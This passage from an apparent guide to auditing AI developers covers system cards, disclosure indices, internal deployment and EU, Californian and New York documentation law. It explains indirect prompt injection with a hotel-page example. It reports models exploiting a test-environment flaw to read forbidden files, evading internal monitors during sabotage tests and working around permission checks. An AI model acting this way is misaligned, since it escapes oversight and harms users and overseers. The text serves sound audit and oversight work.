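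A good, detailed system card does make the audit cheaper. Anthropic states which configuration it used for each test, so an auditor can request the logs of one particular test on Mythos instead of "all safety testing". OpenAI wants evidence that several organisations can reuse. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments should disclose, starting with the exact system tested, and describes how the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write common criteria for such assessments. OpenAI would have to answer the same questions less often, and auditors with small budgets would benefit too.

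Cards also contain findings from outsiders. One of Anthropic's outside testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. This is better evidence than the developer's own assurance, but the reader gets it through the developer, and Anthropic itself rated the incident as low severity. The auditor should ask for the tester's original report and the terms under which the tester worked.

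People may also dispute a developer's decision even when an outside estimate is available. A few days before Mowshowitz reviewed the Mythos 5.2 card, the evaluator METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic decided that the new model had not crossed its threshold for this risk, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. To settle the dispute, an auditor would need to see how Anthropic reasoned from the measurements to its decision.

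### Tracing one number back to its records

A good test of a system card, proposed in the essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, is whether an outsider can get from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the protections and the remaining risk. Its author read cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and concluded that readers can trace such claims only part of the way to the record of the decision.

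One claim in the Astra card, about indirect prompt injection, shows what the rest of the path would require. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. For example, a hotel's web page might include a line telling a booking agent to send the user's card details elsewhere. OpenAI reports that the share of attacks resisted "climbed from 96.23% to 99.79%", presumably compared with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

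If both figures are right, failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a roughly eighteenfold improvement. An auditor would ask for the following records before relying on that:

| Record | What the auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| Test set | How many attacks there were, of what kinds, and whether any also appeared in training |
| Prompts and settings | Which version of the model OpenAI tested, with which tools, and whether extra filters were on |
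| Raw outputs, including the agent's actions | Whether the agent resisted the attack or simply crashed before reading it |
| Scoring rules and individual verdicts | Whether a partial leak counted as a failure, and how often a person checked the automated scoring |
| Failed, repeated and excluded runs | Whether staff discarded bad results or reran the test until the score improved |
| Runs behind the 96.23% | Whether the older model faced the same attacks under the same conditions |
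| Decision memo | Who relied on the result, what score would have delayed the release, and who disagreed |

The uncertainty in a failure rate depends on the size of the test. A rate of 0.21% could mean one failure in 476 attempts or 210 in 100,000. The true rate could plausibly exceed 1% in the first case, but it probably lies between 0.18% and 0.24% in the second, provided the attempts were independent. Many of them may have been variations on a few attacks, which would make the result less certain.

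OpenAI also calculated the percentage per query, or each time the model had to respond. An agent may process hundreds of hostile messages. If each one independently had a 0.21% chance of succeeding, an agent that met 100 of them would fail at least once about 19% of the time. For one set of jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to talk the model out of its refusals, the same card uses a stricter measure, under which the model fails if it gives way in any of a series of attempts. An auditor with the raw results could recalculate the injection figure the same way.

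OpenAI trained Astra to resist prompt injection with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and its internal injection tests also use GPT-Red. A model may learn to resist one attacker's methods while remaining vulnerable to others. OpenAI took half of its fixed set of jailbreak prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, and the auditor should ask whether it did the same for the injection tests. OpenAI also had the security firm Gray Swan run a separate injection test, and the logs from that test would also help the auditor.

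Records of failed runs are worth keeping, even if they look like clutter, because they can help uncover errors like the wrongly configured health test. OpenAI found that error itself and corrected the published scores. Finding a similar error in the injection test would require the settings for every run, including those left out of the system card.

The decision memo may not exist. Perhaps the safety team reported 99.79% in a meeting, and nobody had decided beforehand what score would be too low. In that case the auditor could still confirm the percentage, but should not conclude that the test would have stopped a bad release.

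### How much developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of an index that measures how much AI companies disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators: 34 about the resources behind a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. The companies could then clarify their practices.

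The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM, where FactSheets began, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

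The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Some of the fall may be due to Wan and colleagues changing the indicators and adding companies, such as xAI, that scored badly. But Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, and some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

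The 2024 edition suggests that companies disclose more when asked. When the researchers first requested reports, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some indicators, such as an organisation chart and the division of computing power between teams, cover information that auditors should also request. But the index measures only disclosure, so a company can score well by publishing figures that nobody has checked.

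Disclosure about dangerous abilities is just as uneven. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven developers. On biological and chemical risks, it found that Anthropic described more than ten evaluations in great detail and Google DeepMind gave a moderately detailed account. It found nothing from DeepSeek.

Some system cards are published late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that it still had no model card. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. One governance expert called the card it eventually published "meager", according to Fortune, and Meta's card for Llama 4 drew similar criticism. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model.

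Google did better with its latest leading model. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its release in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October 2026, and Google DeepMind gives the same date for the model card. For older models, Google's list is a poor guide to whether cards were published on time, because it gives the date each card was last updated. The card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, is dated June 2025, months after the first version appeared. An auditor checking whether a developer publishes on time should ask for each card's publication history and when customers first got access to the model.

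### Models used inside the company

A system card normally accompanies a product, so a model that only employees use may never have one. That model may still write the company's software, generate training data or help test the next model. A hidden flaw in it could then spread to products that do have cards.

Developers had little guidance on what to disclose about their internal use of models until *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) listed questions in four categories. The paper covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if customers can also use it. This seems right, because a model may have far wider permissions on its developer's own machines than in a customer's chat window.

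The Astra card is a useful test of the list because it has a section on internal deployment. The table compares that section with some of the questions:

| Category | Examples of what Charnock and colleagues want to know | What OpenAI's section on internal deployment gives |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on AI research tasks; share of internal computing power they use | Astra's hacking ability and capacity to act alone call for safeguards even inside the company |
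| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews | Staff use Astra models as coding agents |
| Safety mitigations | Protections in place; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Encryption, access controls, monitoring whenever the model uses tools, and alignment tests that must come before internal use |
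| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Restricted access at first; staff who can stop a task; a pause for work that did not meet the new rules |

The section gives useful information about protections but very little about usage. Other parts of a card can fill some gaps. For example, OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in this card that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers ask it to attempt sabotage. Even so, an auditor would have to ask how long the agents work unsupervised and how many of their changes to training code an expert reviews.

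Anthropic and Google also report on internal use. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around its safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs). Even a share that small could include many cases, since 0.01% of a billion completions would be 100,000. The auditor needs to know how many completions there were, what share Anthropic monitored, and how often the monitor misses such behaviour. Google's report has a section on the parts of its AI research that are becoming automated.

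Developers have some good reasons for saying less in public. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research could reveal a company's plans and push rivals to speed up. Describing its monitoring in detail could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues propose short public summaries, with the details going to regulators and trusted outsiders such as auditors. They admit this does not help a company that fears what an outsider would think of its practices. Such a company may still gain from finding its weaknesses early, though its managers may disagree.

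If a developer will not answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it finds some?
- How do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safety protections are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The answers may be easiest to put in a section of the system card, but that section would probably cover only the model being released. The company might be using a stronger, unreleased model for research. Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. Some state laws already require regular confidential summaries of internal risks, which could supply much of the material.

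A regular report still contains only the developer's own claims. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false statement would remain on record. But that only deters developers who expect someone to check their claims, and few people can check claims about models that never leave the company. Outsiders have begun to get the access they need. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues also describe a later assessment of internal risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR could use each company's strongest internal models.

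*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies explain why they have omitted a category of evidence from a report, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. An auditor can ask for the same explanation when a system card omits, for example, how long internal agents run unsupervised. If the developer measured this but kept it confidential, the auditor can ask to see the figure in private. If the developer never measured it, the auditor should report that.

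## Documentation required by law

Laws in the European Union, California and New York require AI developers to record much that system cards leave out. Most of these records go to regulators, and an auditor under an ordinary contract usually has no legal right to read them. But a developer is generally free to share its own files, so an auditor can start by asking for the records it has already prepared for regulators.

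### The technical file for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act places detailed documentation duties on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as choosing between job applicants. Others belong to products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must prepare a technical file with nine parts, which the European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out:

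1. a general description, including the system's intended purpose, its version and the instructions for use;
2. how the developer built and tested it, including design choices, training data, computing resources and cybersecurity;
3. how well it works, for whom, what could go wrong and how people oversee it;
4. why the chosen performance measures suit this system;
5. the risk management process;
6. relevant changes over the system's life;
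7. the technical standards the developer applied;
8. the developer's formal declaration that the system complies with the law;
9. the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

The second part would help an auditor most. It must include test logs, as well as test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An auditor of the hiring tool could therefore see who signed off a bias test and ask them how they chose the sample of applicants. The developer must also explain its main design choices and trade-offs, and its assumptions about the people the system will be used on.

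According to the European Commission's *Article 11*, the file is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, which are outside assessors that a national authority has approved. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. An auditor of a small vendor may therefore need to ask for more of the records behind the form.

These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring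 tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers for years without a technical file. If the tool is intended for public authorities, the vendor has until August 2030 to comply.

The Omnibus also specifies what a developer must provide when another company turns its system into a high-risk one. For example, a firm that adapts a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants becomes legally responsible for a high-risk system that it did not build. The chatbot's developer must give the firm enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide targeted access for testing. The firm would then have some records of the original system to show its own auditor. However, the developer has none of these duties if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious developers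 may well say this.

### What a notified body may demand

The vendor of the hiring tool will have to prepare a technical file, but no outsider has to read it before the tool goes on sale. Developers check their own compliance for most sensitive uses. According to the Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, the outside assessors known as notified bodies currently handle only biometric systems among these uses, such as remote face recognition. For AI in medical devices and similar products, existing product law determines whether an outside assessor takes part.

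Where one does, the European Commission's *Annex VII* lets the assessor go further in stages:

1. The assessor reads the technical file and the documents on how the company manages quality.
2. Where its task requires it, the assessor gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate.
3. The assessor can demand more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests are unsatisfactory, the assessor must run its own.
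4. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, the assessor can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters.

The developer must also let the assessor visit the places where it designs and tests the system, and must report planned changes that could affect compliance. The assessor returns for periodic audits and may test the system again.

Giving assessors access to the model only as a last resort protects trade secrets. But an assessor who must first show that all other checks have failed may never get the deeper access that Goyal and colleagues found decisive for catching a developer who swaps a model's answers.

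### The file for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Annex XI lists what their developers must document. Its first section applies to all of these developers, except some who release open-source models, and covers the model's design, training, data, computing power and energy use. The second section applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and adds test methods and results, attempts to make the model misbehave, and the structure of the wider system.

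These duties took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Omnibus left Annex XI unchanged.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign still have to obey the Act, but their files may look different, making them harder for auditors to compare.

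The Code splits the Annex XI file between two of its chapters. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the transparency chapter deals with the first section of the annex and the safety chapter with the second. The transparency chapter comes with a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Beside each field, ticks show whether the information is meant for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), for national authorities, or for downstream companies that build the model into their own systems. Some fields give different readers different amounts of detail:

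| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses; acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100–500 billion | The same range |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Amount of training, test and validation data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
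| Length of training | In days, by calendar and by hardware | A range, such as 1–3 months | No |
| Type of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for the main training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |

Developers should give downstream companies their part of the completed form without being asked. Officials receive their part only if the AI Office requests it for a stated purpose, and they receive only the items strictly necessary for that purpose. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. A completed form may therefore go unread by officials for years.

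The form has no column for auditors. An auditor hired by a downstream company will normally see only what that company received, which excludes the reasons for the training choices. If the developer hires the auditor, it can share the AI Office's version, and the auditor should ask for it.

Wan and colleagues found that companies publish least about their training data and computing power, so even a short private account of these would be new to most auditors. The form also includes evidence of the model's authenticity where available, such as a secure hash. This is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. An auditor who has the files can use it to check that they are examining the model described in the form.

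The form is brief. The Commission recommends 20 words on the model's architecture and 200 on why the developer made its main training choices. The form has no fields for test results or incidents, so an auditor could not use it to check a claim that the model is safe.

### The Model Report

For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety chapter requires a second and much fuller document. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers write a Model Report and give the AI Office access to it by the time they release the model in the EU. They may not redact anything unless national security law requires it. The report covers:

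- the model's design, training, versions and system prompt, the rules it should follow, and how the company uses it to develop or oversee other models;
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, when that reasoning would stop holding, and how it decided to go ahead;
- all test results relevant to systemic risks, with the methods, scoring and some sample outputs;
- the safety and security measures and their limitations;
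- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no outside evaluator took part;
- how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

This is much closer to what an auditor needs, because the developer has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and an auditor can then check whether any of them has already occurred. The report does not have to include exact threshold scores, like the one Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's card.

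The minimum number of sample outputs is too small to reliably reveal rare failures. The developer must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, plus any outputs that were important to its own understanding of a risk. At the 0.21% failure rate that OpenAI reported for prompt injection, five random samples would have only about a 1% chance of including a failure, and an auditor would need roughly 1,400 for a 95% chance. The European Commission allows the AI Office to request a sufficiently large sample, but an auditor would have to get the same right through a contract.

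Developers include outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality terms allow, so a contract could also keep a critical report out of the AI Office's copy. To find such gaps, an auditor can ask for a list of every outside evaluation of the model, whether or not the developer attached the report.

The developer must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, such as a serious incident or new tools for the model. If the developer plans the change, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Its most capable models need a new report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed. Each update comes with a change log, but the log records changes to the report, so it may omit smaller changes to the model.

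A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late without breaching the Code if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. An auditor checking whether the developer reported on time needs both versions and their dates.

Under the Code, companies should make someone responsible for checking their risk management, with outside assurance "as appropriate", but the Code does not require an outside audit.

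### California and New York

The American state laws rely more on publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months.

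Because SB 53's threshold is based on computing power, a developer that trains efficiently could build a very capable model that the law does not cover. An auditor should therefore not assume that a model without a transparency report is weak.

Companies may redact what they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An auditor knows that a full version exists and can ask to read it in confidence, as METR did when it reviewed the redactions in the safety document.

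New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so large developers will have to publish similar documents and may make similar redactions.

Neither law requires an outside audit, but SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risks. A compliance reviewer could check a company's practice against that description, even if it gives little detail.

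### The Digital Services Act's handover list

The EU's Digital Services Act, written mainly for social media, online shops and search engines, requires yearly independent audits of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This requirement will soon cover OpenAI. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

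The rules for these audits, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), contain an unusually explicit handover list. Before the auditor carries out any procedure, the company must supply:

- a description of its internal controls for each legal duty, with supporting documents;
- the indicators and benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and all present and past measurements;
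- its own preliminary analysis of the risk of breaking the rules and of its controls missing errors, if it has made one;
- an account of who decides what, including the role of the compliance department;
- information about its IT systems and data, and explanations of the relevant algorithms and how they interact.

The requirement to supply all past measurements is especially useful because it stops a company from showing only its best month. The item on risk analysis is weaker because a company that never analysed its risks has nothing to supply.

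The auditor receives the items on this list at the start. The company must then give access, without undue delay, to all the data the audit needs, including personal data, and to its systems, test environments, staff and premises. Auditors choose their own samples and write their report without interference. If they have reasonable doubts about what the company has told them, they must run tests. The company and auditor also sign an agreement on how to request data and settle disputes, and attach it to the audit report.

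The European Commission's definition of a "misstatement" covers errors and omissions, deliberate or not, in what a company tells its auditor, as well as errors in the test environment. Giving the auditor a test version of ChatGPT with stricter filters than the public one could count as a misstatement, even if nobody intended to deceive.

The scheme still has weaknesses. The company chooses and pays its auditor. Auditors also have to base their criteria on information from the company, including the benchmarks it uses to judge itself. They may criticise those benchmarks in the report, but a company with undemanding benchmarks starts with an advantage. Brown reported that early auditors had trouble assessing algorithms, and this may be part of the reason.

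The audit of ChatGPT may also be narrow. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a system related to search. If so, the auditor would have a strong case for asking how OpenAI trained the underlying model. Even then, the audit would cover OpenAI's duties under the Digital Services Act, such as assessing risks to elections and minors, and not every safety claim the company makes.

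The first audit report on ChatGPT is due by about January 2028, because the audited period starts four months after the company is notified and the auditor has a year from that date to finish.

### Is a legally complete file enough?

A developer that has prepared every document the law requires might reasonably object to further requests, because lawmakers decided what the file should contain and gathering more takes staff time. For some questions, the file is enough. For example, if a customer only wants to know whether the developer prepared its documents before launch, the dated documents and the launch date may be all the customer needs.

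But under EU rules, the technical file is only a starting point. A notified body that has received a complete file can still ask for the training data, run its own tests and, in the end, examine the model. Auditors under the Digital Services Act can also go well beyond the documents they first receive. In a voluntary audit, an auditor checking a similar claim would probably need at least as much access.

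The hiring tool shows where the gaps are. Suppose its vendor offers a complete Annex IV file in support of its claim about selection rates:

| What the auditor needs to know | What the technical file contains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the vendor calculated the rates correctly | Test methods, logs and signed reports; accuracy for particular groups | Individual decisions about real applicants |
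| Whether the vendor dropped some applicants from the figures | How it selected and cleaned its data | The raw records, including the people it dropped |
| Whether one customer uses a stricter cut-off score | Instructions for use; the forms in which the vendor sells the tool | A list of customers and their settings |
| How the vendor recorded applicants' sex | Labelling procedures | An interview with whoever did the labelling |
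| Whether the gap has widened since launch | The plan for monitoring the tool | The results of that monitoring |

The vendor could comply fully with Annex IV and still be wrong about the tool's selection rates. The Annex IV documentation covers how the vendor designed and tested the tool, but the claim about selection rates depends on what happened when employers used it.

Developers prepare these EU files for models and systems that they put on the market, so a research model that only employees use may have neither a technical file nor a Model Report of its own. In an organisation-wide audit, the auditor might learn of such a model from the summaries that SB 53 requires, but would still need the company's inventory of models.

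The developer also writes almost everything in these files, but it has a reason to be careful because regulators can punish false statements. Under the Omnibus rules on EUR-Lex, for example, a company can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect or misleading information about a system the office supervises. A private auditor has no such power, but can benefit from it by asking for the exact copy that went to the regulator. If the developer offers a different version, the auditor can ask what changed and why.

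Auditors working for the AI Office could eventually obtain records that a developer might refuse to show a customer's auditor. The Omnibus allows the office to appoint independent auditors to help it supervise certain systems, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying model and those that form part of very large platforms or search engines. The office can order a company to give access to such a system, explain how it works and preserve the relevant data. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that resists an inspection or a formal demand for information.

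## Limits on intended use

Intended-use limits are the developer's statement of what a system is for, who may use it and under what conditions, and what nobody may use it for. The EU's technical file opens with the system's intended purpose, and the test results later in the file mean little without it. The UK government also lists boundaries of use among the things auditors need to know.

The scan reader whose developer claims that it finds 95% of fractures might find 97% of those in adults but only 80% of those in children. The overall figure would still be about 95% if nine in ten fractures in the test set were in adults. A children's hospital using the software would miss one fracture in five.

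The developer's statement of intended use determines which people, tasks and conditions the auditor should test, and where the conclusion stops applying. If the statement limits a fracture-detection tool to adults, the auditor tests it on adults, reports 97%, and adds that the conclusion does not cover children. If it says only "for use in hospitals", the auditor cannot tell which patients the developer's claim covers. Likewise, the European Commission's *Article 3*, the EU AI Act's list of definitions, defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose.

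### Four things that resemble a use statement

| Term | What it covers | Who decides the content |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-use limits | Where the developer stands behind the system, and where it does not | The developer, in one statement |
| Intended purpose (AI Act) | What the system is for in law | The developer, through everything it tells customers; regulators can disagree with its reading |
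| Reasonably foreseeable misuse (AI Act) | What people will predictably do with the system anyway | The developer predicts it; auditors and regulators can add to the list |
| Acceptable-use policy | What customers must not do | The developer, as a condition of service |
| Behaviour specification | How the model should respond | The developer |

The legal definition of intended purpose covers what a developer says in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation, so a single written statement of purpose does not settle it. Auditors should ask for dated copies of all these materials.

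Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It need not be malicious. For example, a doctor on a night shift might run a child's scan through a tool meant for adults because the children's specialist has gone home. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises the definition for leaving unclear whose intention counts and whether anyone must state it in advance. The first criticism seems overstated, since the Act ties intended purpose to the provider, its usual word for the developer. The second is fairer, because a regulator may infer a purpose the developer never wrote down.

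An acceptable-use policy lists what customers may not do, such as commit fraud. A doctor can comply with it and still give the scan reader an image too blurred to read.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's behaviour specification, describes the model and not the whole product, and that separate usage policies cover what people should do with it. OpenAI also treats the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. An auditor therefore can't cite the Spec as evidence of current behaviour but can take criteria from it, and OpenAI has published a set of tests that compare its models with the Spec.

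The auditor also needs the version of the guidance that applied to the model being tested. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026, reorganised the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. The company also changed some default behaviours and retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An auditor who tests a September model against the October text may record failures to follow guidance that OpenAI had not yet issued. Many of the Spec's rules are defaults that a business customer or user can override, so an auditor of a deployer's chatbot needs to know which ones the deployer changed.

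### What a usable statement contains

Here is how the scan reader's developer might fill in the fields:

| Field | Example | How the developer enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Emergency doctors and radiologists who have completed the training | Personal accounts, opened after training |
| Tasks | Flagging possible wrist and ankle fractures | The software rejects other body parts |
| Languages | Doctors' notes in English or French | A language check sends other notes to a person |
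| Inputs | X-rays of patients aged 18 or over, from five listed machines | The software reads the age and machine type in the file |
| Tools and permissions | Can read the image archive; cannot change patient records | Read-only account |
| Required human checks | A doctor records a finding before the patient leaves | The result stays provisional until then |
| Known failure conditions | Plaster casts and metal implants | On-screen warning only |
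| Prohibited uses | Deciding insurance claims | Contract only |

The last column describes how to test each limit. The auditor can give the software a child's X-ray and check whether it rejects the image. The ban on insurance work has no technical control to test, so the auditor has to ask how the developer would detect a breach and whether it has ever acted on one.

Drafts often include vague limits, such as "Use with appropriate human oversight," because they are easy to agree on. No hospital could fail that one. A testable version might read: "Before each patient is discharged, a doctor views the scan and records a finding. The vendor checks each hospital's logs monthly and suspends any hospital where more than 1% of patients lack a recorded finding."

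The auditor could now draw 300 patients at random from a hospital's logs. If doctors recorded a finding for all 300, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of patients in the logs lack one. But the timestamps might show doctors recording their findings two seconds after the software displays its own, which suggests that they are copying it. The hospital would then be following the limit without serving its purpose. A better limit would require the software to hide its result until the doctor has recorded a finding.

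### A general-purpose model

Chatbot developers cannot fill in the "tasks" field as precisely. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a developer presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's examples or marketing promote it.

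The law firm DLA Piper (2026) objects that this in effect presumes broadly marketed systems to be high-risk, and that developers may find the presumption hard to rebut. The guidelines are a draft and would not be binding even in final form, but auditors can already use the consistency check. If a chatbot's terms forbid medical use while its website shows a doctor asking it about an X-ray, the auditor should give the exclusion little weight.

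An auditor can't test "anything a customer might ask", so the developer and auditor have to agree on a list of uses to test. The developer should also say which other uses it allows but has not tested, since the audit's conclusion won't cover them.

Sometimes the deployer can supply a narrower statement of intended use. *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, from ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria, advises buyers of AI systems to define each system's scope, context, purpose and expected risk, and the countries involved, before they ask vendors for proposals. An auditor of a hospital's reception chatbot could test the chatbot against the hospital's statement, then check that the statement stays within the uses the model's developer allows.

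### A limit that exists only on paper

In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people. X first responded with a post on 4 January warning anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content. Mediaweek's *UK launches investigation into Elon Musk's Grok AI* reproduces the post. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January.

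Two days later xAI, which develops Grok, restricted image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that the restriction applied to Grok's public posts but not to the Grok Assistant on X, and that it relied partly on blocking by country. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its investigation open.

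An auditor who had read only X's rule, or tested only Grok's public posts, could have concluded that the limit worked. The developer should therefore list every way people can reach the model, such as the website, app and API, and state which limits apply to each one and in each country. Ofcom lists an accessible complaints process and adequately staffed moderation among the measures companies can take. Records of both would also help auditors, because they would show how soon a company could have noticed that users were ignoring a rule.

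### A deployer that goes beyond the limit

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to screen job applicants with Copilot, its AI assistant, but an employee of a customer does so anyway. The customer could then take on the developer's legal duties, like the firm that adapts a chatbot for hiring. A lawyer quoted in the article calls this a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might not notice that they have taken on these duties. It is less clear whether one employee acting against company rules would be enough to transfer them.

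The auditor has to work out who must provide which records. If Microsoft had consistently excluded recruitment, the customer would need its own technical file. If Microsoft's sales materials had promoted Copilot for recruitment, responsibility would fall on Microsoft under the European Commission's draft. To tell these situations apart, the auditor needs the terms and sales materials as they stood when the customer bought the product, and the customer's instructions to its staff.

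In an audit of the developer, a customer's breach of the use limits matters mainly if the developer knew about it or could easily have known. For example, a developer that reads a support ticket about a forbidden use and then renews the customer's contract has in practice accepted that use.

### Wider use inside the company

A public coding agent might work in one folder and ask before deleting anything, while the version for the developer's own staff runs overnight with permission to change training code. The public use statement would be accurate, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about the riskier internal use.

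The AI Act can cover tools that a company never sells, because a company can put a system into service under the Act by using it itself in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a research model may lack both a statement of intended use and a technical file.

The auditor should ask for a separate internal statement with the same fields. Researchers may reasonably object that they can't list their tasks in advance, since their job is to explore. But they can still write down what the model may access or change without approval, which filters are off, and who can grant it more permissions. In the internal statement, the permissions field sets most of the limits that the tasks field sets for a product.

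### Narrow limits and real use

Critics of use statements worry that a developer can narrow its audit by limiting the uses it claims for its tool. Once the scan reader's developer has written "adults only", it doesn't have to test the tool on children, and its headline figure rises from 95% to 97%. Any fracture the tool misses in a child then counts as misuse by the hospital, though hospitals with children's wards may keep buying the tool.

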